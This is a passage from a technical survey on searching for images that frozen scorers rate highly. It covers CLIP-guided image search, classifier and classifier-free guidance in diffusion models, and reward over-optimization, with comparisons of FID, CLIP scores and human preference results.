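Σ (224/r)² ≈ 224² / (2f), with the sum over r from 2f to 224,

as long as f is well below the limit of 112 cycles. By this estimate, a wave with one cycle changes about 10 times as fast as a wave with 10 cycles. The Fourier parameterization favours coarse waves even more, with a ratio of 100 for the same two waves.

Fort and Whitaker report that the power spectrum of a generated image falls as 1/f², as it does in photographs, and take this as a sign that their method leads to natural images. But the calculation suggests that the parameterization would produce this spectrum almost regardless of what the image shows. If the gradient were equally strong at all frequencies, the first step would produce waves with amplitudes proportional to 1/f, so their power would be proportional to 1/f². Random noise with that spectrum looks like clouds. A matching spectrum shows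 that the image doesn't have too much fine detail, but it is weak evidence that the image depicts anything.

The main evidence for the method is a comparison of three pictures:

| Search | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Raw pixels | Adversarial patterns |
| Raw pixels, with augmentation and three CLIP models | Some structure, but no coherent picture |
| Layers, with augmentation and three CLIP models | A natural-looking picture |

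Fort and Whitaker add that the layers are not sufficient without shifts and noise, which agrees with what Frans and colleagues found for strokes.

Most of the other evidence also consists of pictures: 18 captions with one image each, four runs each for a volcano and a winter night in Cambridge, and examples of flags, edited photographs and style transfer. Many are clearly recognizable, but Fort and Whitaker did not ask people or a held-out model to identify them. They note that quality varies between runs and captions, and they found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing images, for no obvious reason. Until someone explains this, good pictures from one CLIP model are a poor guide to what another will produce.

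Wybitul and colleagues tested DAS more systematically, with Gemma 3 as the scorer and GPT-5 as the held-out judge. When they gave GPT-5 the category, for example by asking which animal was in the image, it recognized more than half of the animals and about 70 percent of the seasons in images made from Gemma's first layer. Guessing among the four seasons would give 25 percent. Without the category, GPT-5 reliably recognized only the animals. These rates do not measure DAS alone, because a failure could come from the search or from Gemma's representation.

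### Written words and other unwanted content

CLIP also gives high scores to images that contain the words of the caption. In CLIPDraw's picture for "Yeti taking a selfie", letters resembling "Yeti" appear in a corner. For "Third Eye", similar words are scattered across the drawing, and the picture for "hashtag" repeats the word many times.

This probably results from CLIP's training. Images on the internet often contain words that also appear in the accompanying text, so reading those words helps match the two. Kazemi and colleagues cite earlier work that found units in CLIP that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and images of its written name.

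Written words differ from adversarial patterns because people can read them too. They remain legible after a shift, a small rotation or added noise, so augmentation does little to remove them. Using several CLIP models may not help either, since all of them have probably learned to recognize text.

The usual remedy is a *negative prompt*, a second text that the image should not match. For the "hashtag" drawing, Frans and colleagues maximized

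cos(f(x), u) − 0.3 · cos(f(x), v),

where f is CLIP's image encoder, u is the encoded caption and v is the encoding of "Words and text". The new drawing had fewer words and showed faces like those on social media. Fort and Whitaker use the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" in the same way, with a weight of −0.3 or −0.6, to keep CLIP from spelling out the caption. They also give "multiple exposure" a weight of −0.3 to avoid several overlaid pictures.

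If u, v and the encoded image all have length 1, the expression above is the dot product of the encoded image with u − 0.3v. With a negative prompt, the search therefore still moves towards a single point in CLIP's space, without a separate detector for text. The negative prompt works only as well as v captures what people want to avoid, which may explain why Frans and colleagues found that many negative prompts had almost no effect. They looked for a negative prompt, such as "a low-quality drawing", that would improve every drawing, but did not find one.

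An image can match its caption closely and still contain things the caption does not mention. Kazemi and colleagues ran the search three times for "A beautiful landscape", and Stable Diffusion's safety filter flagged all three images as sexual or otherwise unsafe. In CLIP's space, the words closest to the caption were harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", but those closest to the finished image included obscenities. For one actress's name, the filter flagged 94 of 100 images. The filter is a trained model and could be wrong about such unusual images, but the results also varied with the CLIP model's training data. Flags for celebrity names were much less common with a model trained on a dataset called LAION-2B, and more common again with models trained on LAION-400M.

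They found a similar effect for gender. Of 100 images optimized for "A successful student in university", a second CLIP model classified 98 as showing a man. When the caption specified a man or a woman, more than 99 percent of the images matched. The second model may share some of the first one's associations, so this is weaker evidence than human labels would be.

### Searching the weights of a small network

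*Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough measurements. It parameterizes the image as an *implicit neural representation*, a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The search changes this network's weights and leaves CLIP frozen.

The regular patterns that fooled AlexNet also came from small networks that compute colour from position, so the parameterization alone is no guarantee of a recognizable picture. D’Orazio and colleagues add several other constraints:

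1. **A starting image.** They find a photograph whose caption is close to the requested one, blur it, and train the small network to reproduce it. During this training they perturb the weights on purpose, so that later changes are less likely to ruin the picture.
2. **A corrected target.** They take the 256 captions closest to the requested one, together with their photographs, and find the rotation that best moves the encoded captions onto the encoded photographs. They apply the same rotation to the requested caption, which reduces the effect of the modality gap.
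3. **A coarse-to-fine schedule.** Different layers of the small network control coarse and fine detail. The search changes the coarse layers fastest at first and then moves on to the finer ones.
4. **A pull towards photographs.** An additional loss keeps the encoded image close to the encodings of a few related photographs.

The search takes 400 steps and averages CLIP's encodings over 32 altered copies of the image.

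The second step addresses a weakness of captions as targets. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that optimizing toward another image's encoding produces more realistic images than optimizing toward a caption's, and suggests that the modality gap is the reason.

D'Orazio and colleagues used 10,000 MS COCO captions to compare methods that rely on an unmodified CLIP model and no trained generator. The last column is the CLIP score multiplied by 100.

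| Method | What the search changes | FID | CLIP score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kazemi and colleagues | Pixels, at increasing resolution | 140.1 | 61.4 |
| DAS, one CLIP model | Layers at every resolution | 161.8 | 22.7 |
| DAS, three CLIP models | Layers at every resolution | 121.6 | 36.9 |
| D’Orazio and colleagues, random start | Weights of a small network | 92.7 | 46.9 |
| D’Orazio and colleagues, full method | Weights of a small network | 72.5 | 38.6 |

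The pixel search has by far the highest CLIP score but the second-worst FID. D'Orazio and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the encoded caption. The same conflict appears when they remove parts of their own method. In a test with 1,000 captions, the full method had an FID of 107.1 and a CLIP score of 38.8 (FID tends to be higher for smaller samples). Removing the weight perturbation, the rotation or the pull towards photographs raised the CLIP score to between 43.0 and 49.5, but also raised the FID to between 111.3 and 121.0. Removing only the coarse-to-fine schedule made both worse, with an FID of 185.1 and a CLIP score of 30.5, and produced stripes that appeared early and stayed.

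Because the full method uses real photographs, some of its realism comes from them rather than CLIP. The version with a random start uses none of these photographs and still has a better FID than DAS, so they explain only part of the improvement. In another test, the search began from an unsuitable image, such as a lake for a caption about a bowl of oranges. The finished pictures still showed what the caption described, but kept some of the starting image's layout and colours.

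All these pictures remain far from photographs by this measure. On the same benchmark, a latent diffusion model from 2022 has an FID of 23.3, and CLIPAG, which first trains CLIP adversarially, has one of 42.3. D'Orazio and colleagues say they want to show how much visual structure a frozen CLIP model already contains, not to compete with trained generators.

Researchers also still run searches against a frozen CLIP model for purposes other than making images. *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) uses CLIP to measure how well a design's appearance matches its description, and the design must also meet physical requirements.

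### What text-to-image systems use today

Current text-to-image systems train a generator in advance instead of running a search against CLIP for every picture. DALL-E 2 was an important step between the two approaches. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) describes how OpenAI froze CLIP and trained a diffusion model, the decoder, to turn CLIP's image encodings back into images. A second model predicts a suitable image encoding from the caption. Many images share almost the same encoding. The decoder has learned from real images which of them are likely, whereas a search has to get this information from its priors.

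Many text-to-image systems are now based on diffusion models, which have moved from working on pixels to a compressed latent code (Shirvani, *Image Generation Models*, 2026). A newer family uses *flow matching*, which trains a network to predict which direction to move a noisy sample so that it gradually becomes an image. These models can produce high-quality images in fewer steps.

Frozen encoders remain useful in these systems. Many generators use CLIP's text encoder to process the caption, and some samplers add CLIP's gradient as guidance. Other recent models train their generators to match the features of a frozen image encoder. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (November 2026) trains a model to generate the features themselves, level by level, from deepest to shallowest. The model learns from features that the encoder computed from real images, so it learns which features occur together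 in them, which a search for the highest score does not take into account.

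## When does classifier guidance in diffusion models go wrong?

Classifier guidance goes wrong when the classifier's gradient is unreliable on partly denoised images, or when a high guidance scale lets that gradient outweigh the diffusion model. It then tends to produce realistic pictures that don't show the target class, pictures with a few strange details, or sets of pictures that all look alike, and only rarely images that look like noise.

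### From Bayes' rule to a guided step

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given a class y is p(x)p(y|x)/p(y). Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to x removes p(y), which leaves

∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y|x).

The diffusion model supplies the first term and the classifier the second. Gradient ascent on this sum would search for a single best image. A diffusion sampler also adds random noise, so its images should cover the whole distribution p(x|y).

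At each step, an unguided sampler draws a slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, where Σ describes the noise in that step. To aim for class y, the sampler has to multiply this density by p(y|x). Dhariwal and Nichol approximate log p(y|x) near μ by a straight line with slope g = ∇ log p(y|x). The logarithm of the product is then, up to a constant,

−½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) + (x − μ)ᵀg = −½(x − μ − Σg)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ − Σg) + ½gᵀΣg.

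The last term does not depend on x, so the result is again a normal distribution with covariance Σ, but its mean is now μ + Σg. With a guidance scale of s, the mean becomes

μ + sΣ∇ log p(y|x).

The straight-line approximation requires the gradient to stay nearly constant over the distance that the step's noise typically covers. This is reasonable when the sampler takes many small steps. Some samplers add no fresh noise, so Σ is zero and the shift would be too. For these, Dhariwal and Nichol instead subtract a multiple of g from the diffusion model's predicted noise.

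### How much a prior can hold back

Suppose an image consists of only two numbers, x₁ for coarse structure and x₂ for fine detail. Natural images follow the normal distribution N(0, diag(1, 0.01)), so the standard deviation is 1 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. The score is log p(y|x) = x₁ + x₂ + c, where c is a constant, so its slope is 1 in both directions.

Plain gradient ascent moves equally fast in both directions and never stops. After 1,000 steps of size 0.1 it reaches (100, 100), which is 100 standard deviations from the average in coarse structure and 1,000 in fine detail. Guidance with scale s instead samples from a density proportional to

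exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/0.02 + s(x₁ + x₂)),

which is a normal distribution with mean (s, 0.01s) and the original covariance. The prior therefore reduces the shift in fine detail a hundredfold. At s = 10, though, the mean is (10, 0.1). The fine detail is one standard deviation from the average, but the coarse structure is ten, far outside anything in the training data. So a strong prior can remove the fine patterns and still leave an exaggerated picture. Oversaturated colours are one of the faults that Sahu and colleagues list from earlier experiments with guidance.

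In a real sampler, the noise in a single step is about equally strong for every pixel, so multiplying the classifier's gradient by Σ does little to damp fine detail. Most of the damping comes from the denoising between guided steps, which removes detail unlikely in natural images.

The straight-line score also exaggerates the danger for classifiers, because a log-probability cannot rise above zero. If the classifier's probability is 1/(1 + exp(−x₁ − x₂)), the slope of the log-probability in each direction is 1 − p(y|x), which shrinks as the classifier becomes confident. The most probable guided image then has x₁ of about 1.6 at s = 10 and about 3.3 at s = 100. A logit does not level off like this. Levelling off can also do harm, because once a meaningless pattern has made the classifier confident, guidance hardly pushes the image towards the real object.

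### More guidance helps, then hurts

In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol first used their noise-aware classifier to guide a diffusion model that had no class labels. If the classifier's gradients were exact, a guidance scale of 1 would be correct. At that scale, the classifier gave the finished images about a 50 percent probability of belonging to the target class, but the images did not show the class. Raising the scale to 10 increased the probability to nearly 100 percent and produced images that matched the class, such as recognizable corgis for "Pembroke Welsh corgi".

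They measured quality mainly by FID, which gets worse when images look unnatural or lack variety. *Precision* is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones in feature space, and *recall* is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without class labels | None | 26.2 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
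| Without class labels | 1 | 33.0 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without class labels | 10 | 12.0 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With class labels | None | 10.9 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With class labels | 1 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With class labels | 10 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The model without labels did worse with guidance at a scale of 1 than with no guidance. This suggests that the classifier gave gradients that were too weak or partly wrong, even though it had trained on noisy images.

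A guidance scale of s replaces p(y|x) with p(y|x)^s. Suppose two images are equally natural, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for the target class. At a scale of 1, the first image is 1.8 times as likely as the second, and at a scale of 10 it is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times as likely. More guidance helps at first because it removes images that don't clearly show the class. After that it removes correct but less typical images, so precision keeps rising while recall falls. The model with labels already receives the class as input, so it reaches this point at a lower scale.

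A higher guidance scale s also multiplies any error in the gradient. Sahu and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far a guided sampler can stray from the ideal result, and in that bound the squared gradient error is multiplied by s². The bound also includes division by P(y)^s, where P(y) is the share of class y in the data. For one of 1,000 equally common classes and a scale of 10, the divisor is 10⁻³⁰, so the bound is too loose to be useful at the scales people use.

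### Failures with noise-aware classifiers

Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples. However, the probabilities near 100 percent came from the same classifier that guided the images, so they can't be used to confirm that the images aren't adversarial.

*Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance* (Dinh, Liu and Xu, 2023) shows images that a noise-aware classifier assigned to classes such as "leopard" with high confidence, even though their features were badly formed. Guidance also reduced variety. Generated images of Brittany spaniels mostly showed the face from the front, while real photographs also showed the dogs in action and in varied surroundings.

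Dinh and colleagues trace both problems to competition between classes. Guidance raises the target class's probability partly by lowering the probabilities of other classes, so it can remove features that related classes share. A Brittany spaniel's body looks like that of many other spaniels, so it helps the classifier less than the face does.

Their remedy, Progressive Guidance, adds the gradients of related classes early in sampling and gradually shifts the weight to the target class. The starting weights depend on how similar the text descriptions of the classes are. In one example, the weight of "leopard" rose from 0.0022 at the start to 0.36 halfway and 0.99 at the end, while "tiger" started at 0.0016 and fell almost to zero. The image had clear tiger features early in sampling but showed a leopard when finished.

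Dinh and colleagues first adjusted the guidance scales so that both methods had nearly the same FID. They then checked the results by averaging how often a group of held-out classifiers gave the intended label.

| Method | Held-out accuracy | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary classifier guidance | 79.7% | 4.58 |
| Progressive Guidance | 85.0% | 4.56 |

So images from ordinary guidance usually get the intended label from other classifiers too, unlike most fooling images found without a generator. Classifier-free guidance, which needs no separate classifier, reached 87.1 percent at an FID of 3.95.

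Classifiers also mislabel real photographs, so these figures do not mean that one image in five was adversarial. *DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 labels 76.2 percent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. The guided images may therefore be easier to classify than photographs, perhaps because they are more typical of their class. A higher score on this test could reflect either fewer adversarial features or less variety, although matching the FID partly controls for variety.

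Dinh and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, which they could not solve. Sometimes the diffusion model overrides the classifier, and the finished image lacks the features of the target class and gets a low score, which correctly indicates the failure.

### Classifiers that have trained only on clean images

Training a new classifier for every diffusion model is inconvenient, and thousands of ready-made scorers already exist, but most were trained only on clean images. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier only on clean, artificial pictures of four kinds of sports ball. It labelled 99.2 percent of clean images correctly but only 26.7 percent of noisy ones, which is about the accuracy of guessing. During guidance, its gradients at neighbouring steps were almost at right angles, as random directions in a high-dimensional space usually are.

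A common solution, which the EnergyDPS sampler also uses, is to give the classifier an estimate of the finished image. The diffusion model predicts the noise ε̂ in the half-finished image xₜ, and subtracting all of it at once gives

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − a) · ε̂) / √a.

Here a is the same number as in the formula for adding noise. The classifier scores x̂₀, and backpropagation carries the gradient through the classifier and the diffusion model to xₜ. This takes extra memory and time, but it works with any differentiable scorer. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the approach *training-free guidance*.

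The estimate x̂₀ is the average of all the clean images that could have produced xₜ. Early in sampling, this average is blurry. If half of the possible images show a cat and half show a dog, exact guidance would run the classifier on each image and average the probabilities. Training-free guidance instead runs the classifier on a single blend of cat and dog, and the resulting probability may be quite different from that average.

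Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, tracked the loss while guiding an ImageNet diffusion model towards "indigo bird" with an ordinary ResNet-50. They compared it with the loss on 100 real photographs of the class. The loss fluctuated while the image was very noisy, then fell quickly. It reached a low level even in a sample that failed to show the bird.

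They then removed the diffusion model to look at the classifiers' gradients alone. Starting from a random background, they took 1,000 gradient steps towards "cock" and "goldfinch" with four classifiers:

- **An ordinary ResNet-50** produced no recognizable object.
- **The same ResNet-50 with random augmentation** produced the colour and shape of the bird.
- **A noise-aware classifier** produced an image resembling the target. The noise level that it received as an input fell from high to low over the 1,000 steps.
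- **A classifier with adversarial training** produced by far the most vivid picture.

These examples cover two bird classes and include no ratings or held-out scores, but they support the view that training a classifier on noisy images makes its gradients more meaningful, though not fully reliable.

### Why noise makes gradients smoother

Shen and colleagues explain the advantage of noise-aware classifiers through smoothness. Take any loss between 0 and C, however jagged, and average it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They prove that the slope of the averaged loss can't exceed

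C√(2/(πσ²)).

With C = 1, the limit is about 8 at σ = 0.1 and 0.8 at σ = 1. Noise averages out narrow spikes in the loss, which adversarial patterns often depend on.

The limit is weakest near the end of sampling, when little noise remains and the sampler fills in fine detail. The proof also concerns an exact average over noise, while a real noise-aware classifier learns its own function from noisy images. And a small gradient can still point in the wrong direction. Still, when Sahu and colleagues compared classifiers with about the same error in their probabilities on a simulated two-class problem, the smoother ones had much smaller errors in their gradients.

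Averaging an ordinary classifier's gradient over many noisy copies of the estimate x̂₀ could smooth the classifier in principle, but an image has so many dimensions that this would take an impractical number of copies. Shen and colleagues instead average the gradient over ten versions of x̂₀, each shifted, resized, recoloured or partly blanked out. This raised the time per sampling step only from 0.54 to 0.57 seconds, because the classifier is small compared with the diffusion model.

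To test the method on text prompts, they guided an ImageNet diffusion model with one CLIP model and measured the CLIP score with a larger one. Their images scored 27.7 on average, while four other training-free methods scored between 24.3 and 25.9. With a diffusion model of faces, their FID (lower is better) was 33.3 when a map of facial regions guided the images, compared with 38.7 for the best alternative. When sketches guided the images, it was 41.3 compared with 47.2, and when text did, it was 41.3 compared with 41.7.

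The full method also adapts the step size, so these comparisons do not show how much of the gain comes from augmentation. The two CLIP models are closely related and may share some weaknesses. Shen and colleagues say that adversarial gradients cannot be fully removed without further training.

Several methods in this comparison also use *time travel*. After a guided step, the sampler adds noise to return the image to the previous noise level, then repeats the step. Shen and colleagues explain that this helps because the added noise covers up small unnatural changes, which the diffusion model can then replace with natural detail.

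### What the diffusion model does to the gradient

Backpropagation through the diffusion model also changes the gradient's direction. The chain rule multiplies the classifier's gradient at x̂₀ by the derivative of x̂₀ with respect to xₜ. Sastry and colleagues prove that, for an ideal diffusion model, this derivative is proportional to the covariance of the clean images that could have produced xₜ. The multiplication strengthens changes that distinguish one plausible image from another and weakens all others.

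In the two-number example, we add noise with standard deviation σ to an image drawn from N(0, diag(1, 0.01)). The derivative of the estimate in a direction with variance v is then v/(v + σ²).

| Noise σ | Coarse direction | Fine direction | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0099 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

At high noise, the diffusion model reduces the classifier's push on fine detail about fifty times more than its push on coarse structure. This protection against adversarial texture has almost disappeared by the last steps, so a sampler guided by an ordinary classifier could get the layout right and still add such texture at the end.

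Sastry and colleagues used the same idea to improve noise-aware classifiers, giving them both the noisy image and the estimate x̂₀ during training and guidance. FID improved from 2.81 to 2.34 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.44 to 5.24 on ImageNet, while precision and recall barely changed. The classifier's accuracy on noisy ImageNet images also rose from 33.8 to 36.1 percent, so part of the gain may come from better classification rather than better gradients.

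### Keeping the direction steady

In *GradCheck*, Vaeth and colleagues combined the estimate x̂₀ with the Adam optimizer, which steadies the direction by averaging recent gradients. They generated 64 images for each setting and measured accuracy with the same classifier that guided the images.

| Guidance | Ordinary classifier: FID | Ordinary classifier: accuracy | Noise-aware classifier: FID | Noise-aware classifier: accuracy |
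| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 126.5 | 15.6% | 26.6 | 96.9% |
| Estimate x̂₀ | 103.3 | 39.1% | 38.1 | 81.3% |
| Adam | 127.5 | 15.6% | 26.6 | 92.2% |
| Both | 24.3 | 85.9% | 34.5 | 78.1% |

Adam alone did not help the ordinary classifier, because a steady direction doesn't help if it is meaningless. The estimate alone helped a little. Together they gave the ordinary classifier a slightly better FID than the noise-aware one, although small differences in FID mean little with only 64 images. Using both changes made the noise-aware classifier's results worse.

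A year later, the same group ran a larger test in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), guiding a model of small face photographs towards the attribute "female". An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to chance before the image was a quarter of the way to pure noise. Classifying the estimate x̂₀ instead restored accuracy at most noise levels. But guidance also needs steady gradients, and the classifier's gradients still changed more from step to step than those of a noise-aware classifier.

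Their best method replaces each gradient g with a moving average,

νₜ = 0.99νₜ₋₁ + 0.01g,

where the subscript t counts the guided steps and the average starts at zero. If the gradient stayed constant, the average would reach only 10 percent of its strength after 10 steps and 63 percent after 100. This deliberately weakens guidance early on, when the classifier's gradients are least reliable. Across 50,176 images, the method had an FID of 13.9 relative to real photographs of women, better than the noise-aware classifier achieved. On the sports balls, the FID relative to real baseballs fell from 155.2 without guidance to 18.5 with it.

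The group then guided a larger, publicly available face model trained by others. The guiding classifier labelled more than 99 percent of the images as female, and the FID relative to photographs of women improved by 7.5 points. But where the unguided model would have produced a man's face, guidance only altered it slightly towards what the classifier labels as female. Vaeth and colleagues do not report how people or a held-out classifier would label these faces. This failure is much harder to see than static or coloured dots, because the pictures look like ordinary portraits and only someone who knows the intended label would notice anything wrong.

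### Over-optimization with a perfect scorer

All these failures could come from flaws in the classifier. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that guidance can overshoot even when the score is simple and has no flaws. The paper studies normally distributed data with density p(x) and the score r(x) = −‖x − a‖², which is highest at a target point a. The goal is to sample from a density proportional to p(x)exp(λr(x)), where λ acts as the guidance scale.

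Exact guidance averages exp(λr) over all the clean images that could have led to xₜ. Practical methods use only one or a few samples. In this example, guidance from one sample gives, on average, the same gradient as scoring the estimate x̂₀.

Suppose the data have a variance of 1 and λ is 1. Exact guidance moves the mean two thirds of the way to the target and reduces the variance to 0.33. One-sample guidance moves the mean slightly past the target, to 1.08 times the original distance, and reduces the variance to 0.14. The samples score higher than they should and are too similar to each other. Dhariwal and Nichol found the same pattern at high guidance scales.

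Using more samples helps little. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that with k samples, the result stays within a constant times √(log k) of the one-sample result. Going from 8 samples to 64 raises √(log k) only from 1.4 to 2.0.

Their remedy weakens guidance while the finished image is still uncertain. It replaces λ with

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λv),

where v is the variance of the clean images that could have produced xₜ. The guidance starts weak and reaches full strength at the end, much as with the moving average. The correction is exact only when the data are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, so for real images v depends on a setting that the user has to tune. They also applied it to FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, with a reward model as the scorer, and found that it reduced over-optimization there too.

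The same shortcut can also fail to move an image far enough. Suppose the data form two distant clusters of equal size, with a score of 0 everywhere in one and −R everywhere in the other. Exact guidance with λR = 5 would produce an image from the better cluster 99.3 percent of the time. Practical guidance does so only half the time at any scale, because the score is flat within each cluster and its gradient is therefore zero. Generating several images and keeping the one with the highest score helps. With n images, the chance that at least one lies in the better cluster is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 94 percent for four.

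The scorer's own flaws still matter. A real scorer can have adversarial patterns, and selecting the highest-scoring of many images can also favour them. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats over-optimization of reward models as an adversarial attack and takes gradients from a smoother version of the reward model. Kawar and colleagues instead use adversarial training to make guidance classifiers more reliable.

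## Do higher scores mean better pictures when the images come from a generator?

Higher scores mean better pictures up to a point. A moderate search for higher-scoring images usually produces images that people and held-out scorers also rate higher. A stronger search keeps raising the score, but the images lose detail, stop matching the prompt or start to look alike. A held-out scorer may not detect this decline if it is closely related to the scorer used in the search.

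### Guidance without a classifier

The usual measures of image quality also depend on classifiers. FID uses image features from a classifier called Inception. The *Inception score* uses the same network's labels, and is high when the network labels each image confidently and the whole set covers many classes. Classifier guidance follows a classifier's gradient, so Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, asked whether it improves these measures simply because it attacks classifiers of this kind.

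To find out, they removed the classifier. In *classifier-free guidance*, a single diffusion model trains on labelled images, but the training procedure replaces the label with a blank at random, for example 10 or 20 percent of the time. The model therefore learns to predict the noise both with the label, ε(xₜ, c), and without it, ε(xₜ). At every step, the sampler runs the model both ways and uses

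(1 + w) · ε(xₜ, c) − w · ε(xₜ),

where w sets the strength of the guidance. At w = 0 this is ordinary sampling with a label. Larger values exaggerate whatever difference the label makes to the prediction.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which implies that a classifier's gradient equals ∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x). A diffusion model's noise predictions estimate both terms, up to a common factor, so their difference can replace that gradient. But for real networks this difference is generally not the gradient of any function, so Ho and Salimans argue that following it is not a gradient attack on a classifier.

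They tested the method on ImageNet at 128×128 pixels with 256 sampling steps.

| Guidance strength w | FID | Inception score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

The best FID, 2.43, is lower than the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol reached with classifier guidance. Good results on classifier-based measures therefore don't require a classifier's gradient. Classifier guidance could still get its scores by exploiting weaknesses in those measures, because two methods can reach similar scores for different reasons.

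The table also gives a reason to distrust the Inception score. Between w = 0.3 and w = 4, the score more than doubles, while FID becomes much worse than with no guidance. Strongly guided images have saturated colours and vary less. The sampler never used the Inception network, so a score can keep rising after the images stop improving, even when nothing is optimizing for that score.

### The GLIDE test

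In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) compared guiding a generator toward a caption with and without a scorer, and asked people to judge the images. The generator, GLIDE, has 3.5 billion parameters and already takes the caption as an input. For *CLIP guidance*, they also guided it with the gradient of the dot product between CLIP's encodings of the image and the caption. They trained a noise-aware ViT-L CLIP to provide this gradient, and computed the CLIP scores with a different model, OpenAI's public ViT-B/16.

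Classifier-free guidance did as well as CLIP guidance, or nearly as well, on the trade-offs between precision and recall and between FID and Inception score. But CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much further. Nichol and colleagues suspected that it was producing adversarial examples for the scoring model rather than images that matched the captions better.

In the human test, raters saw two 256×256-pixel images and chose either the better match for a caption or the more photorealistic image. If they saw no significant difference, each method got half a win. Nichol and colleagues first used such comparisons to find each method's best guidance scale, then compared the methods at those scales, collecting 1,000 comparisons for each question. They summarized the results as Elo scores, the ratings used in chess.

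| Method | Photorealism | Caption match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier-free guidance | 82.7 | 110.9 |
| CLIP guidance | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| No guidance | −88.6 | −106.2 |

If one method's Elo score is d points higher than another's, its expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which gives the following rates.

| Comparison | Photorealism | Caption match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier-free guidance over CLIP guidance | 71% | 62% |
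| CLIP guidance over no guidance | 52% | 69% |
| Classifier-free guidance over no guidance | 73% | 78% |

So the CLIP score ranked the two guidance methods in the wrong order. But CLIP guidance did beat no guidance on caption match 69 percent of the time, so part of its gain in score was real. The guidance made almost no difference to photorealism.

The held-out scoring model differed from the guiding model in size, patch size and image resolution, but it still failed to expose the problem. By contrast, only about 1 percent of the white squares with coloured dots that fooled one OpenCLIP model also fooled a closely related one. A related scorer can thus catch patterns that exploit one particular network, but it will miss anything that CLIP models generally overrate. The human test does not show what the ViT-B/16 overrated in GLIDE's images, so the adversarial explanation remains a hypothesis.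 Training the guiding model on noisy images did not prevent the problem.

### Optimizing the noise

Since 2023, many searches have used reward models to score images. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network that uses an image's CLIP features to predict how highly people would rate its looks, without using the prompt. HPSv2 and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images. ImageReward predicts similar preferences but is built on BLIP.

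One way to search against such a scorer is to change a diffusion model's starting noise. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the starting noise z determines the finished image M(z). The search can then follow the gradient of s(M(z)) with respect to z while keeping the generator and scorer frozen. This method scores the finished image, whereas most guidance methods score an estimate made partway through sampling.

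Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) call their version DOODL in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*. Ordinary backpropagation through 50 sampling steps would need close to a terabyte of memory, so they use a reversible sampler that recomputes the intermediate images instead of storing them. They average the score over 16 crops and rescale z to its original length after every optimization step.

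They guided Stable Diffusion with a CLIP model trained on LAION's data and measured the result with OpenAI's CLIP. The score was about 3 percent higher than with guidance on the one-step estimate of the finished image. On a set of unusual prompts, the share of images that people judged to match the prompt was also higher, by 11.3 percent compared with plain Stable Diffusion and by 6 percent compared with one-step guidance.

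The results for looks were less clear. With the aesthetic predictor as the scorer, people preferred DOODL's image in 58 percent of 128 comparisons with the original, and preferred the original in 31 percent. When DOODL was compared with one-step guidance, people preferred DOODL's image 48 percent of the time and the other image 45 percent. Wallace and colleagues note that DOODL warped the content more often.

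*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the search more freedom by also optimizing the noise that the sampler adds at each of its 50 steps. The table compares this method with other ways of raising a score with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The results in each column come from searches that optimized that column's score.

| Method | Time | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
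| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 2 seconds | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.1 |
| Best of many samples | 10 minutes | 6.53 | 0.298 | 22.1 |
| Noise optimization | A few minutes | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.1 |
| Fine-tuning with the scorer's gradient | About 12 hours, once | 8.94 | 0.330 | Not reported |

These scores don't show whether the pictures improved. When Tang and colleagues maximized brightness for the prompt "black duck", the duck was white after 50 steps. They attribute this to unusual noise. A diffusion model trains on random noise, and an optimizer can move the noise z to values that random sampling would practically never produce.

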